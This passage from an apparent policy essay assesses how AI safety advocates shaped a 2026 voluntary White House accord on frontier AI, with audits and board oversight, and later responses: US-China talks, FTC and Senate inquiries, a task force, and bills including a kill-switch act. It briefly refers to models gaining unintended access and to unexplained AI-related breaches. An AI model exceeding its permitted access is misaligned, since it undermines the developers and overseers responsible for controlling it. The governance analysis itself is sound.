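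It is much the same kind of story as Kingdon's meeting on the aeroplane, and it invites the same mistake. The seating plan may explain why Zuckerberg held the pen, but the ideas in his draft were already in circulation. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sums it up as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists four layers, each with some precedent:

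| The accord | Earlier versions |
|---|---|
| Controls against cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and against models gaining unintended access | The companies' promises to Biden in 2023; the safety frameworks that California requires |
| An internal team to check that the controls work | The companies' existing safety teams |
| An independent outside auditor | SB 1047; the Illinois law; the FRONTIER Act |
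| An independent committee of the board | A 2025 recommendation that companies disclose how their boards oversee AI |

The auditor is the part most likely to have come from advocates, who had sought mandatory audits in SB 1047. But by 2026, OpenAI had also included audits in its blueprint for a federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the blueprint's main requirements, including audits, depended on steps it didn't spell out. Zuckerberg could have found the idea in OpenAI's blueprint, so its similarity to what advocates had sought is weak evidence that they were necessary for it. Advocates had more to do with making audits respectable enough for competitors to propose.

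The advocates did not get the legal force they had wanted. The accord creates no penalties, gives few details about the audits, and says only that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time". State laws and the bills in Congress probably gave the companies a reason to offer something. If so, advocates also influenced the accord by making the alternative look worse.

No government adopted the advocates' most ambitious plans either. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, had detailed one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their agreement would halt dangerous advances in AI until developers could make them safely. The breaches made that proposal easier to defend, but the White House chose the mildest proposal available.

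### Other responses since September

Xi's visit also led the two governments to agree on a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). Scientists from both countries had recommended closer contact for years, as had diplomats, and Biden's officials had already held talks on AI with their Chinese counterparts in Geneva in May 2024. Too many people had supported the idea to credit the advocates alone.

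The investigations are partly a response to the breaches. Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The Federal Trade Commission is examining OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, but its inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, according to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026). Democrats have promised many more investigations when they take over Congress in January 2027.

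On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials who have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. They are supposed to consult public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies, so safety advocates may be heard this time, unlike in August.

The new Congress will have plenty of AI proposals ready. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a FRONTIER Act that would let the commerce secretary suspend a model posing an imminent catastrophic risk. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their systems, as SB 1047 would have done in 2024. Sanders's bill would pause advanced AI development until a new agency exists to protect the public. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined an AI safety caucus that plans to help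 write such bills.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which would require outside reviews and let the government ask a judge to block a model in extreme cases. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that the bill borrows language from California's recent laws. The bill would also override some state laws on the same subjects. Scott Wiener, who won a House seat in November, wants federal safety standards that outsiders verify.
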